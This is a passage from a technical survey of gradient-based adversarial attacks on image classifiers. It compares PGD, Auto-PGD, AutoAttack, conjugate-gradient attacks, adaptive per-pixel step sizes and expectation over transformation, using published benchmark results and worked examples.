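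On average over the 43 models, adding momentum to PGD with a step size of ε/4 lowered robust accuracy by 0.18 points, and switching to Auto-PGD lowered it by another 0.84. That further drop combines the effects of changing the step size and returning to the best point. The tables include no version of Auto-PGD without momentum, so they don't show how much momentum contributes to it. Momentum may matter more in Auto-PGD than at a fixed ε/4, because Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, the step size at which momentum helped most.

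Croce and Hein also attacked six models under an L2-norm budget, where the attacks follow the rescaled gradient instead of its sign. With the cross-entropy loss, momentum changed robust accuracy by at most 0.1 points at each of the three step sizes. This fits the idea that momentum mainly reduces the overshoot caused by sign steps.

### Independent comparisons

Two later studies that propose their own attacks found similarly small differences on adversarially trained models. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* reports results for plain PGD with a fixed step of ε/4 and for Auto-PGD on 15 CIFAR-10 models. Both used cross-entropy and 100 steps without restarts. Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy by 0.05 to 0.52 points more than PGD, with a median of 0.20. A small part of this difference may come from Auto-PGD's random starting point, since PGD started from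 the clean image.

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 of the most robust public models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With cross-entropy loss and 100 steps, the gap between PGD and Auto-PGD ranged from 0.10 points in favour of PGD to 0.41 in favour of Auto-PGD, with a median of 0.15. The gap was widest on ImageNet, at 0.22 to 0.41 points.

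These gaps measure the combined effect of momentum and step-size control, so Auto-PGD's form of momentum can contribute at most a few tenths of a point on models of this kind, unless it offsets harm done by the other changes. A large reported gain over PGD on such a model probably has a cause other than momentum.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Auto-PGD became widely known as part of AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled in the same paper. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it:

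- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** makes one run of 100 steps.
- **Targeted Auto-PGD** makes nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at a different wrong class. It uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that stays the same if someone multiplies all the class scores by a constant.
- **Targeted FAB** uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, again for nine wrong classes.
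- **Square Attack** changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

One CIFAR-10 model shows why the set includes a second loss function. Under cross-entropy, it kept 78.94% accuracy against all six versions of PGD and against Auto-PGD. The model's predictions are so confident that the computer rounded nearly all of its cross-entropy gradients to zero, and neither averaging zeros nor changing the step size can produce a useful direction. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduced the model's accuracy to 44.5%.

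Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers on defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave a lower figure than the published one on 21 models, and the targeted version did so on 45. Both versions use the same momentum and step-size rule, so the difference must come from the loss, the targets and the targeted version's use of nine times as many steps. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

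RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, uses AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy. According to *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, the two produced a consensus on how to evaluate a defence. The defence's developers first run AutoAttack and can then add adaptive attacks, which target the specific weaknesses of their model. The leading CIFAR-10 model in the tests by Xie and colleagues has 73.98% accuracy under plain PGD, 73.84% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 71.10% under the full AutoAttack.

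### Standing and criticism in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual reference. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), a comparison of training methods, calls it the standard benchmark for modern networks, and *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it the most reliable evaluation to date. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses it for its measurements, as does *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which credits its fixed settings, convergence checks and diverse attacks. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) described Auto-PGD step by step as a remedy for the problems of PGD.

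The fixed settings matter because, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes, measured robustness is particularly sensitive to how the evaluator configures and implements the attack. Automatic step sizes remove one way of making a defence look good by accident. This makes AutoAttack a standard for testing defences, but Auto-PGD alone may not be a strong enough baseline for a new attack. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD fell short of the best result in AutoAttack by as much as 89 points on one model.

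The most common criticism of AutoAttack is that it is slow. Xie and colleagues complain that running it often takes longer than training the model. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack took 22,328 seconds, while a 100-step PGD attack took 766. Their own single attack, which uses a new loss function, took 718 seconds on that model and came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all 29 models they tested.

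AutoAttack also misses some adversarial examples. Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks and measured lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did on all ten CIFAR-10 models they tried. The difference was 0.07 to 0.18 points on nine models and 0.99 points on the tenth. Differences this small are unlikely to change the ranking of defences much, except where models are nearly tied.

Unusual defences may need their own attacks. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) calls AutoAttack the "de facto gold standard" but proposes a separate attack for defences that add dummy classes to the model's outputs. It also cites work attributing overestimates of robustness to rounding errors in gradients, a problem that neither momentum nor a better step size addresses.

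Conjugate gradient attacks compute the weight on the previous direction at every step, whereas Auto-PGD fixes it at 0.25. They have outperformed Auto-PGD on a large collection of robust models.

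## Conjugate gradient attacks: a computed weight on the previous direction

The Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG) replaces Auto-PGD's fixed weight with one computed at each step from the latest change in the gradient. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) compared the two attacks on 64 defended models. ACG had the higher success rate on 63 of them, usually by about half a percentage point. Its weight can be negative, so ACG doesn't average gradients the way momentum does.

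### How the weight is computed

The conjugate gradient method began as a way to solve linear equations, and it can also find the top of a smooth hill. On a long, narrow ridge, steps along the gradient zigzag because each one partly undoes the last. The conjugate gradient method adds a multiple β of the previous direction to the new gradient:

$$s_k = g_k + \beta_k\, s_{k-1}.$$

On a quadratic hill, the right β makes the new direction leave the slope along the previous move unchanged. Let $y_{k-1}=g_{k-1}-g_k$ be the drop in the gradient over that move. The condition is then $\langle s_k, y_{k-1}\rangle = 0$, where the brackets mean multiplying the two vectors pixel by pixel and adding up the products. Solving for β gives the formula that Hestenes and Stiefel published in 1952:

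$$\beta_k = -\frac{\langle g_k,\, y_{k-1}\rangle}{\langle s_{k-1},\, y_{k-1}\rangle}.$$

If every step also has the best possible length, the method reaches the top of a quadratic hill with n variables in at most n steps. ACG loses this guarantee, because a classifier's loss isn't quadratic and the attack uses only the sign of the direction:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_S\big(x_k + \alpha_k\,\operatorname{sign}(s_k)\big).$$

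Searching for the best step length would take extra forward passes, so ACG uses Auto-PGD's step-size rule. The first direction is the gradient, and the attack sets β to 0 if the denominator in its formula is zero.

At each step, ACG computes one β per image and applies it to all of that image's pixels. Ordinary momentum gives the gradients from one and two steps ago weights of μ and μ², while ACG gives them weights of $\beta_k$ and $\beta_k\beta_{k-1}$, which can be negative or much larger than 1.

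### One step on two pixels

Suppose the first gradient, and so the first direction, is (4, 3), and the gradient after the first move is (−3, 4). The drop in the gradient is y = (7, −1). The numerator of β is −(−21 − 4) = 25 and the denominator is 28 − 3 = 25, so β = 1. The new direction is (−3, 4) + (4, 3) = (1, 7), so both pixels move up, whereas PGD would move the first pixel down.

The table adds two other gradients that the attack could have met after the same first move.

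| New gradient | Drop y | β | New direction | PGD moves | ACG moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 4) | (7, −1) | 1 | (1, 7) | down, up | up, up |
| (3, 1) | (1, 2) | −0.5 | (1, −0.5) | up, up | up, down |
| (−1, 9) | (5, −6) | 29.5 | (117, 97.5) | down, up | up, up |

With the gradient (3, 1), ACG moves the second pixel down although both slopes measured for that pixel are positive. Momentum with a positive weight cannot do this, because a sum of positive slopes is positive. With the gradient (−1, 9), the denominator is small, which makes β so large that the new direction is almost the same as the old one.

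### The comparison with Auto-PGD

The 64 models came from RobustBench. Both attacks used 100 steps, five restarts and the same step-size rule. They maximised the margin loss, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The success rates include images the model misclassified before the attack, so each point gained in success rate lowers robust accuracy by one point. The table gives ACG's gain over Auto-PGD in percentage points, calculated from the published results.

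| Dataset | Models | Median gain | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 6.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17 | 0.41 | −0.22 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

The gain of 6.10 points is an outlier, from a network trained with MMA, a method designed to increase the distance between each image and the decision boundary. The next largest gain was 1.18 points. With the DLR loss, ACG did better on all 64 models, and the median gain rose to 0.93 points.

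ACG also needed less computation for the same result. On about three quarters of the models, a single 100-step run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of Auto-PGD, and the two attacks take almost the same time per step.

AutoAttack already seems to find most of the extra adversarial examples that ACG finds and Auto-PGD misses. When Yamamura and colleagues substituted ACG for AutoAttack's cross-entropy Auto-PGD run, the combined success rate changed by at most 0.04 points on seven of eight models and rose by 0.32 points on the eighth. On the MMA model, the standard AutoAttack succeeded on 58.56% of images, compared with 55.77% for ACG and 49.67% for Auto-PGD.

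### Searching more widely

Yamamura and colleagues attribute the gain to a more varied search. With the margin loss, an attack pushes the image towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest score. On CIFAR-10, this target class changed at least once for 42.47% of images under ACG and for 1.36% under Auto-PGD.

The final target classes of ACG and Auto-PGD differed for about 6% of the images where both attacks succeeded, and for 96% of those where only ACG did. If ACG had only been better at moving towards the same class, the final classes would usually have matched. Auto-PGD therefore seems to miss these images mainly because it stays with the wrong target. This would also explain why ACG adds so little to AutoAttack, which already includes runs aimed at nine different classes.

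Output-diversified initialisation, an earlier way to seek varied outputs, uses a sampling method that Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) developed in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*. It relies on restarts, whereas ACG changes its target within a run. One ACG run of 500 steps did about as well as five runs of 100 steps each.

ACG also moved further than Auto-PGD between successive points. The projection cancelled more of Auto-PGD's movement, since its steps kept pushing pixels outward at the edge of the allowed set. In ACG, a negative β can move such a pixel back inward.

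Long moves alone don't prove that a search is varied, because an attack can jump back and forth between the same two places. The researchers therefore defined a Diversity Index for the latest ten points. They link every pair of points that are no more than θ apart and compute the clustering coefficient C(θ). This is the share of a point's pairs of neighbours that are also linked to each other, averaged over the points. The index is

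$$\mathrm{DI}=\frac1M\int_0^M \big(1-C(\theta)\big)\,d\theta,$$

where M is the largest distance between any two points in the allowed set. If the ten points form one or two tight clusters, C(θ) is 1 for most values of θ and the index is close to 0.

ACG had the higher index, especially while its steps were large. But doubling all the distances between the points doubles the index, provided the points still fit inside the allowed set, so part of the difference may only reflect ACG's longer moves.

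### Negative weights and large steps

The textbook method often replaces a negative β with 0. Tests of this change with five restarts on three CIFAR-10 models gave the following success rates in per cent.

| Model | Auto-PGD | ACG without negative weights | ACG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA training | 49.67 | 50.68 | 55.77 |
| Training with unlabelled images | 39.59 | 39.51 | 40.03 |
| Training with data augmentation | 42.91 | 42.88 | 43.15 |

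The formula gave a negative weight at 30% to 41% of steps. Without the negative weights, ACG lost its whole advantage on two models and five of its six points on the MMA model. Positive weights, the only kind that momentum uses, contributed almost nothing. This is strong evidence that ACG's gain does not come from smoothing noisy gradients, though it covers only three models.

The choice of formula also matters. The researchers tried seven published formulas for β on the same three models. The one they chose beat Auto-PGD on all three, but the other six did worse than Auto-PGD on two of them. On the MMA model, the success rate ranged from 44.87% to 55.77% across the formulas. Computing the weight is therefore not an advantage in itself. The researchers didn't test random weights of similar size, so part of the gain could come from any disturbance that sends the attack towards another class.

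Another experiment, on the MMA model only, switched between ACG's and Auto-PGD's directions when the step size first dropped below 2ε. Using ACG's directions first gave a success rate of 55.77%, the same as using them throughout. Using Auto-PGD's directions first gave only 50.85%. In the initial phase, with steps of 2ε, ACG jumps between corners of the allowed set, and β helps to choose the next corner.

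ACG and Auto-PGD use the same step-size rule, so the main comparison separates the effect of the direction from that of the step size. But it tests the direction only under that rule, which starts with very large steps. The switching experiment suggests that β would help much less in an attack that used small steps throughout.

### Correcting very large weights

*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average size of β was below 10 at several steps of an ACG run but reached about 500 at others. When β is that large, the attack nearly repeats its previous direction, as in the last row of the two-pixel table, and the new gradient has little effect. The paper's attack, Rescaling-ACG (ReACG), makes two changes to ACG.

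The first change corrects β. For each pixel, the attack divides the new slope by the previous direction, then averages the absolute values of these ratios. If β is larger in magnitude than this average, the attack recomputes it with each gradient divided by its L2 norm, and uses the result if it is smaller. In the two-pixel example with β = 29.5, the ratios 0.25 and 3 average 1.625, so the correction applies. The recomputed weight is 0.2, and the direction becomes (−1, 9) + 0.2 × (4, 3) = (−0.2, 9.6). The first pixel now moves down, following its new slope. The correction leaves the other two rows of the table unchanged.

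The second change delays the checkpoints at which the attack may halve its step size. The later checkpoints came from an automated search on five CIFAR-10 models. In a run of 100 steps, the first comes at step 43 instead of step 22, so the attack keeps its largest step size for about twice as long.

The researchers tested ReACG on 30 other models, with one run of 100 steps from the clean image. The table gives the median percentage-point reduction in robust accuracy under the margin loss, calculated from the published results for ten models per dataset.

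| Dataset | ACG over Auto-PGD | ReACG over Auto-PGD | ReACG over ACG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

Yamamura and colleagues report that ReACG gained about 0.4 to 0.9 points over Auto-PGD and 0.1 to 0.4 over ACG, and that it did better than both on 90% of the models. Under the margin loss, it beat Auto-PGD on 27 of the 30 models and ACG on 27, but it beat both on only 25 (83%). Under the DLR loss, it beat both on 28. Auto-PGD did better than ReACG on three defences that combine two networks, by up to 0.9 points.

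ReACG changed its target class more often than ACG and moved further at each step, which fits the diversity explanation. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however, it lowered robust accuracy more than ACG only in runs of up to about 200 steps, and ACG lowered it more from 400 steps on. On ImageNet, which has far more classes to choose from, ReACG stayed ahead at every length up to 1,000 steps.

Tests on nine of the models separated the two changes. The table gives the median improvement over ACG in percentage points of robust accuracy.

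| Change to ACG | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected β only | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Later checkpoints only | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Both (ReACG) | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The two changes contributed about equally, but 0.03 points is only three images in 10,000. The researchers didn't try the later checkpoints with Auto-PGD, so ReACG's lead over Auto-PGD partly reflects better step control. The effect of step control is probably small, because ACG with the original checkpoints accounts for most of the lead.

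### Later tests

In a supplementary table, Xie and colleagues report independent results for ACG on seven CIFAR-10 models after 100 steps. One row appears to be a copying error, because its ACG figure is identical to another model's. On the other six models, ACG left robust accuracy 0.04 to 0.11 points higher than their own Auto-PGD runs with the margin loss did, so it had no advantage. They don't state which loss ACG used.

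The ReACG experiments included the same six models, and the Auto-PGD results in the two papers agree to within 0.14 points. For ACG, Xie and colleagues measured 0.24 to 0.33 points more robust accuracy on five of the models than the ReACG paper did, enough to cancel ACG's usual lead. A different loss or setting could explain the difference, and they had little reason to tune a competitor's attack. Still, ACG's lead is small enough to depend on such details.

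Xie and colleagues list AutoAttack's results for all ten CIFAR-10 models in the ReACG tests. On nine of them, ReACG closed between a fifth and a half of the gap between Auto-PGD and AutoAttack. It used 100 steps, while AutoAttack needs thousands.

Changing the loss has produced larger gains than changing β. The attack by Xie and colleagues, which uses only the current gradient for each step, left robust accuracy about 0.9 to 1.0 points lower than ACG did on the six models. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also uses plain sign steps but changes the loss in stages during the attack. On ResNet-34 models, its average success rates were 4.2 to 4.5 points higher than Auto-PGD's, depending on the dataset. The comparison did not include ACG or ReACG.

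## Past gradients as a step size for each pixel

The attacks described so far use past gradients mainly to choose which way each pixel moves, but past gradients can also determine how far it moves. AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam, three methods for training neural networks, divide each parameter's step by the typical size of its past gradients, and several attacks do the same with pixels. (Auto-PGD instead adjusts one step size for the whole image.) Attacks that scale each pixel's step this way have mainly improved transfer. On defended classifiers, their gains in white-box strength are small, and tests of Adam have given conflicting results.

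### The running mean and the running mean square

Adam keeps two averages for every pixel. If $g_t$ is the pixel's slope at step t, they are

$$m_t=\mu\,m_{t-1}+(1-\mu)\,g_t,\qquad v_t=\rho\,v_{t-1}+(1-\rho)\,g_t^2 .$$

The first is the moving average from the momentum attacks. The second averages the squared slopes, so its square root gives their typical size regardless of sign. Both start at zero and are therefore too small at first, which Adam corrects by dividing them by $1-\mu^t$ and $1-\rho^t$. With hats for the corrected values and c for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the attack's step is

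$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_S\!\left(x_t+\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+c}\right).$$

RMSProp and AdaGrad use the newest gradient instead of the running mean, but AdaGrad gives all past squared gradients equal weight and shrinks the overall step size as the run goes on. All three methods need one gradient evaluation per step.

Suppose pixel A has a slope of 0.1 at every step, while pixel B's slope alternates between +1 and −1. The table shows how far each rule moves them per step, as a multiple of α, once the averages have settled. It leaves out AdaGrad's shrinking step size.

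| Rule | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.1 | ±1 |
| Sign of the gradient | 1 | ±1 |
| Sign of the running mean, μ = 0.9 | 1 | ±1 |
| AdaGrad or RMSProp | 1 | ±1 |
| Adam, μ = 0.9 | 1 | ±0.05 |

Adam moves both pixels by the full amount at the first step, because it has no history yet. After that, pixel B hardly moves. Adam needs both averages to slow it down. Dividing each new slope by the typical size doesn't slow pixel B, because the new slope is as large as the earlier ones. Taking the sign of the running mean doesn't either, because even a mean of 0.05 becomes a full step.

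The mean square alone affects the step length when the size of the slope changes. If a pixel nears a peak and its slopes are 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, AdaGrad's fourth step is only 12% as long as it would be with a steady slope. A sign step would still have its full length and could overshoot. If the slopes are instead 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 1, AdaGrad's fourth step is twice as long as with a steady slope. Slopes commonly grow under cross-entropy, because gradients get larger as the model loses confidence in the correct class.

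### The dispute over the sign function

If v is the square of the current slope, dividing the slope by √v leaves only its sign. In 2023, *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* used this identity to describe PGD as ordinary projected gradient ascent in which each pixel has its own step size, α divided by the absolute value of its current slope. In this interpretation, PGD is a version of AdaGrad that uses only the current gradient.

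Critics object that the sign function discards the size of the slopes and so prevents proofs of convergence. Smaller steps don't always solve the problem. Suppose the loss for changes a and b to two pixels is −|a − b| − 0.1|a + b|, a sharp ridge with its top at a = b = 0. While a + b is positive, the gradient is (−1.1, 0.9) on one side of the ridge and (0.9, −1.1) on the other. A sign step always raises one pixel and lowers the other by the same amount, so a + b never changes and the attack never reaches the top, however small its steps. Under AdaGrad, once the attack is moving back and forth across the ridge, both pixels have a typical slope of about 1, so each step lowers a + b by about a fifth of the step size. Proofs that sign steps converge rely on strong assumptions such as a smooth loss, which networks with kinks don't satisfy.

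There are also good reasons to use the sign. It gives the best step wherever the loss is nearly linear, which is the argument behind FGSM. *WITCHcraft* suggests that the strong fluctuations of signed gradients may help an attack escape poor solutions where the gradient is small. An attack also doesn't need to converge, because it succeeds as soon as the image crosses the decision boundary.

### Tests of Adam

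Attackers used Adam before the dispute over the sign function. *A New Ensemble Adversarial Attack Powered by Long-term Gradient Memories* (Che, Borji and colleagues, 2019) notes that Carlini and Wagner's 2017 white-box attack relied on it. Che and colleagues' own attack is black-box and targets networks that output images, such as maps of where people are likely to look. They tried five optimisers, including AdaGrad and RMSProp, and chose Adam. The attack uses its source models in groups of four and passes Adam's running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient from one group to the next. They wanted the average of the squared gradient because a few pixels were quickly reaching their limit while the rest had hardly moved.

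Two studies of white-box attacks on classifiers disagree on whether Adam gives a stronger attack than the sign of the gradient. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports that it consistently did, in attacks with 200 steps and 20 restarts. Its untargeted attack lowered the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 after 100 steps and to 0.001 for the last 50, which was especially helpful against obfuscated gradients. Xie and colleagues compared Adam with sign steps in 100-step attacks on three CIFAR-10 models and three defended ImageNet models, and concluded that Adam did not make the attack significantly stronger.

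The shrinking step size could explain the disagreement, because step-size control also accounts for much of Auto-PGD's advantage over plain PGD. The comparison by Xie and colleagues is recent and includes defended models, but six models are too few to rule out a benefit on other models.

### The momentum-based adaptive matrix

*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (December 2025) introduces AdaMI, which keeps MI-FGSM's running sum of normalised gradients but replaces its sign with a per-pixel scale:

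$$v_{t+1}=\rho\,v_t+(1-\rho)\,g_{t+1}^2,\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi_S\!\left(x_t+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt t}\,\frac{g_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}}}\right).$$

Here $g_{t+1}$ is the running sum, and the published version adds a tiny constant to v. The "adaptive matrix" is a diagonal matrix with one v for each pixel. Adam would use the squared gradients, as a variant called AdaMI-G does.

AdaMI compares the sum with the sum's own past size, so it loses Adam's advantage in the two-pixel example. At μ = 0.9, pixel B's sum alternates between about +0.53 and −0.53, so its typical size is also about 0.53 and AdaMI moves the pixel by the full amount.

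The main experiment used ten steps and a budget of 8/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images that the models classified correctly. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of adversarial examples made on ResNet-34. The transfer column averages the published results for seven other models, two of them defended.

| Attack | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.7 | 13.0 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 13.9 |
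| AdaGrad | 99.8 | 14.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 27.0 |
| AdaMI-G | 100.0 | 27.0 |
| AdaMI | 100.0 | 28.9 |

Momentum raised transfer by 13 points, and AdaMI's scaling added another two. The scaling also raised the average for NCS, a much stronger transfer attack that samples around the image, from 52.4% to 54.6%. The results appear to contain at least one copying error, because MI-FGSM and AdaMI have the same rates on DenseNet-121 in one table as on VGG-16 in another.

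AdaMI's perturbations were also more noticeable. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of altered images is from the originals, was 34.6, compared with 30.3 for MI-FGSM. AdaMI changes the timing of the steps as well as their relative size across pixels. Its running average of squared gradients starts at zero, and it omits Adam's correction for this, so at ρ = 0.9 the first step is 3.2 times as long as MI-FGSM's. With μ close to 1, a pixel with a steady gradient would reach the edge of the budget at step seven instead of step ten. The researchers chose ρ by grid search, so the actual numbers may differ, but some of the transfer gain could come from longer early steps.

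There was no room to improve on MI-FGSM's white-box success on ResNet-34, but there was in a few other tests. On Visformer-S, a vision transformer, AdaMI raised white-box success from 87.4% to 93.4%, but on Swin-T, another transformer, the rise was only from 84.0% to 84.2%. When the researchers attacked three models together, I-FGSM succeeded on 80.1% to 91.9% of images, depending on the model. AdaGrad raised these rates by 2.3 to 3.6 points and MI-FGSM raised them by 5.6 to 13.0. AdaMI's rates were another 0.7 to 3.1 points above MI-FGSM's.

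These gains from momentum are larger than those Dong and colleagues found when they attacked three models at once. The smaller budget left more room to improve on I-FGSM. I-FGSM's step size of ε/10 probably weakened it too, because pixels that reversed direction couldn't reach the edge of the budget.

AdaMI's white-box gains were most consistent against models that answer questions about images. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent. In the second and fourth rows, the models received the question along with text that software had extracted from the image.

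| Model and input | No attack | PGD | MI-FGSM | AdaMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, question only | 47.3 | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, with extracted text | 58.5 | 37.5 | 37.2 | 33.4 |
| PrismVLM, question only | 56.9 | 26.1 | 26.0 | 21.5 |
| PrismVLM, with extracted text | 61.9 | 31.4 | 31.6 | 24.5 |

Momentum with sign steps made little difference here, while AdaMI lowered accuracy by a further 2.4 to 7.1 points. The result may not apply to classifiers, and the different step sizes could again explain part of the drop.

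None of the white-box tests of AdaMI used an adversarially trained classifier, the kind of model on which evaluators most need a stronger attack. Such models appeared only as transfer targets, where AdaMI gained little. In one such test, the success rate was 32.1% for I-FGSM, 32.9% for MI-FGSM and 33.0% for AdaMI. The AdaMI paper acknowledges that some of its gains are marginal, but argues that faster convergence and stability matter too. AdaMI was modestly slower than MI-FGSM, taking 23.8 seconds in a timing test against 20.9.

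### Dropping the sign

An attack can also use the raw gradient, without scaling. *Rethinking PGD Attack* argues that earlier attempts to do this failed partly because they clipped the perturbation after every step. Suppose two raw steps push a pixel outward by 2ε each and a third pushes it inward by ε. With clipping at every step, the pixel's perturbation reaches ε and then returns to 0, even though the three steps add up to 3ε outward.

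The paper's attack, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps a hidden perturbation u that has no limit, and clips only the copy that it feeds to the model:

$$u_{t+1}=u_t+\alpha\,\nabla_x L\big(f(x+\operatorname{clip}_\varepsilon(u_t)),y\big).$$

In the example, u ends at 3ε, so the pixel stays at the edge of the budget. RGD starts from zero, so u is α times the plain sum of all past gradients. RGD is therefore another way to average gradients, but the sum sets the pixel's position instead of its next move. As with other long averages, a pixel whose u is far past the limit needs many inward gradients before it moves back from the edge.

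On 19 combinations of defended model and budget, seven steps of RGD lowered robust accuracy by 0 to 1.15 points more than PGD did, with a median of 0.33. Raw gradients with clipping at every step did worse than PGD on 15 of the 19. The researchers tuned the step size for each attack, so a poorly chosen step size for PGD probably doesn't explain RGD's lead. But the lead shrank as the number of steps rose from 5 to 20, and thorough evaluations use far more than 20.

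*Rethinking PGD Attack* attributes RGD's success to the information in the size of the gradients. The results after one step suggest that the choice of α also matters. Both raw methods start at zero and their first steps differ only in length, but robust accuracy after that step was 58.74% for the clipped version and 55.65% for RGD. Having to tune α is also a practical drawback, because raw gradients vary greatly in size between models. The search for RGD covered α values from 1 to at least 30,000.

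Transfer improved more, with RGD beating PGD by 3.5 to 14.0 points on undefended models and by 0.6 to 5.6 points on defended ones when the adversarial examples were made on ResNet-50 in ten steps. White-box success on ResNet-50 fell by 0.5 to 0.7 points. Dropping the sign seems to help transfer to undefended models even when it slightly weakens the white-box attack.

### What the convergence proofs cover

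The convergence theorem for AdaMI assumes that the loss is concave, meaning that it curves downward everywhere like a dome. It also assumes that the gradients are bounded, that the step size shrinks as α/√t, and that the decay factor falls over time as $\mu\lambda^{t-1}$, with λ below 1. For a simpler version without the per-pixel scale, the proof gives

$$L(x^*)-L(\bar x_T)\;\le\;G\left(\frac{D^2}{2\alpha\sqrt T}+\frac{\mu D^2}{2\alpha(1-\lambda)^2\,T}+\frac{2\alpha B^2}{\sqrt T}\right),$$

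where L(x) is the loss at image x, x* is the best allowed image and $\bar x_T$ is the average of the first T images along the path. D is the largest distance between two allowed images, and G and B are upper limits on the size of the gradient and of the running sum. The bound falls towards zero as 1/√T, the best possible rate for general concave problems. The theorem claims a similar bound for the full attack, but its proof relies largely on an analogy with earlier work on RMSProp.

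That extension seems too broad. AdaMI allows ρ = 0, which turns it into a sign attack with shrinking steps, apart from the tiny constant in the denominator. If μ is also small, the attack gets stuck on the ridge described earlier, even though that loss is concave.

The bound is also far too loose for an attack of practical length. The proof depends on momentum eventually dying out, but the experiments used λ = 0.999, so the decay factor falls by only 1% over ten steps. With μ = 1, the second term in the bound is larger than the first until the attack has taken about a trillion steps. The guarantee also applies to the average of all the images, while the attack returns the last one.

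The theorem's assumption that the loss is concave is the biggest problem for real networks. The AdaMI paper justifies it by observing that a successful attack raises the loss and that the budget is small, but a rising loss can also be linear or convex. Within each piece of a piecewise linear network, cross-entropy is convex, the opposite of what the theorem needs. Mądry and colleagues also found many separate maxima around a single image, which a concave loss can't have.

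Long, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks*, prove a similar bound on the total shortfall over all steps for general convex functions. They treat the attack as minimisation, so assuming convexity is equivalent to assuming concavity when maximising the loss. *ZO-AdaMM* analyses an adaptive momentum method for non-convex problems with constraints. The method is black-box and estimates gradients from the model's outputs. Its convergence rate is worse than that of the gradient-based version by roughly the square root of the number of variables, a factor of about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Without concavity, such analyses can generally show only that an attack approaches a point where no small permitted move raises the loss at a significant rate. That point may be a poor local maximum, and the image there may still be correctly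 classified.

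## Defences that make gradients random, rough or too small

Averaging gradients helps an attack little on most adversarially trained models, because single gradients are reliable enough to follow. Some defences interfere with the gradients by changing the model at random on every call, making its loss surface rough, or making its gradients so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Averaging across steps can help a great deal against randomness. Against a rough loss surface, an attack needs gradients from different points. Averaging cannot recover gradients that have been rounded to zero.

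### Expectation over transformation

A randomised defence draws new random numbers on every call. It may rotate or blur the image by a random amount, for example, or add noise to the network's parameters. Computing the gradient twice at the same point then gives two different answers, and an image that fools the model once may not fool it again. The attacker therefore tries to raise the average loss,

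$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb E_\theta\big[L(f(t(x+\delta;\theta)),y)\big],$$

where t is the random transformation and θ stands for its random settings.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates the gradient of this average. At each step, it draws n random settings, computes the gradient at the current image under each one, and steps along their mean. This mean is correct on average because the gradient of an expectation equals the expectation of the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applied EOT to randomised defences.

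EOT averages out random errors in the gradient, but not systematic ones. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) rebuilt BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of transformations to each image. Some of these, such as JPEG compression, have no usable gradient, so BaRT's original evaluation attacked it through small neural networks that imitate the transformations. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, that attack left 52.3% accuracy. Using exact gradients wherever they existed reduced accuracy to 25.2%. Both attacks used EOT, but it couldn't correct the systematic errors introduced by the imitations.

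### One point or many steps

An attacker with 200 gradient evaluations can take 10 steps with 20 draws each, or take 200 steps with one draw each and leave the averaging to momentum. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a result for smooth convex problems, in which the error after T noisy gradient steps is of order 1/T + σ/√T, where σ is the typical noise in a gradient. Averaging n draws reduces the noise to σ/√n, but a budget of N evaluations then pays for only N/n steps. The error becomes

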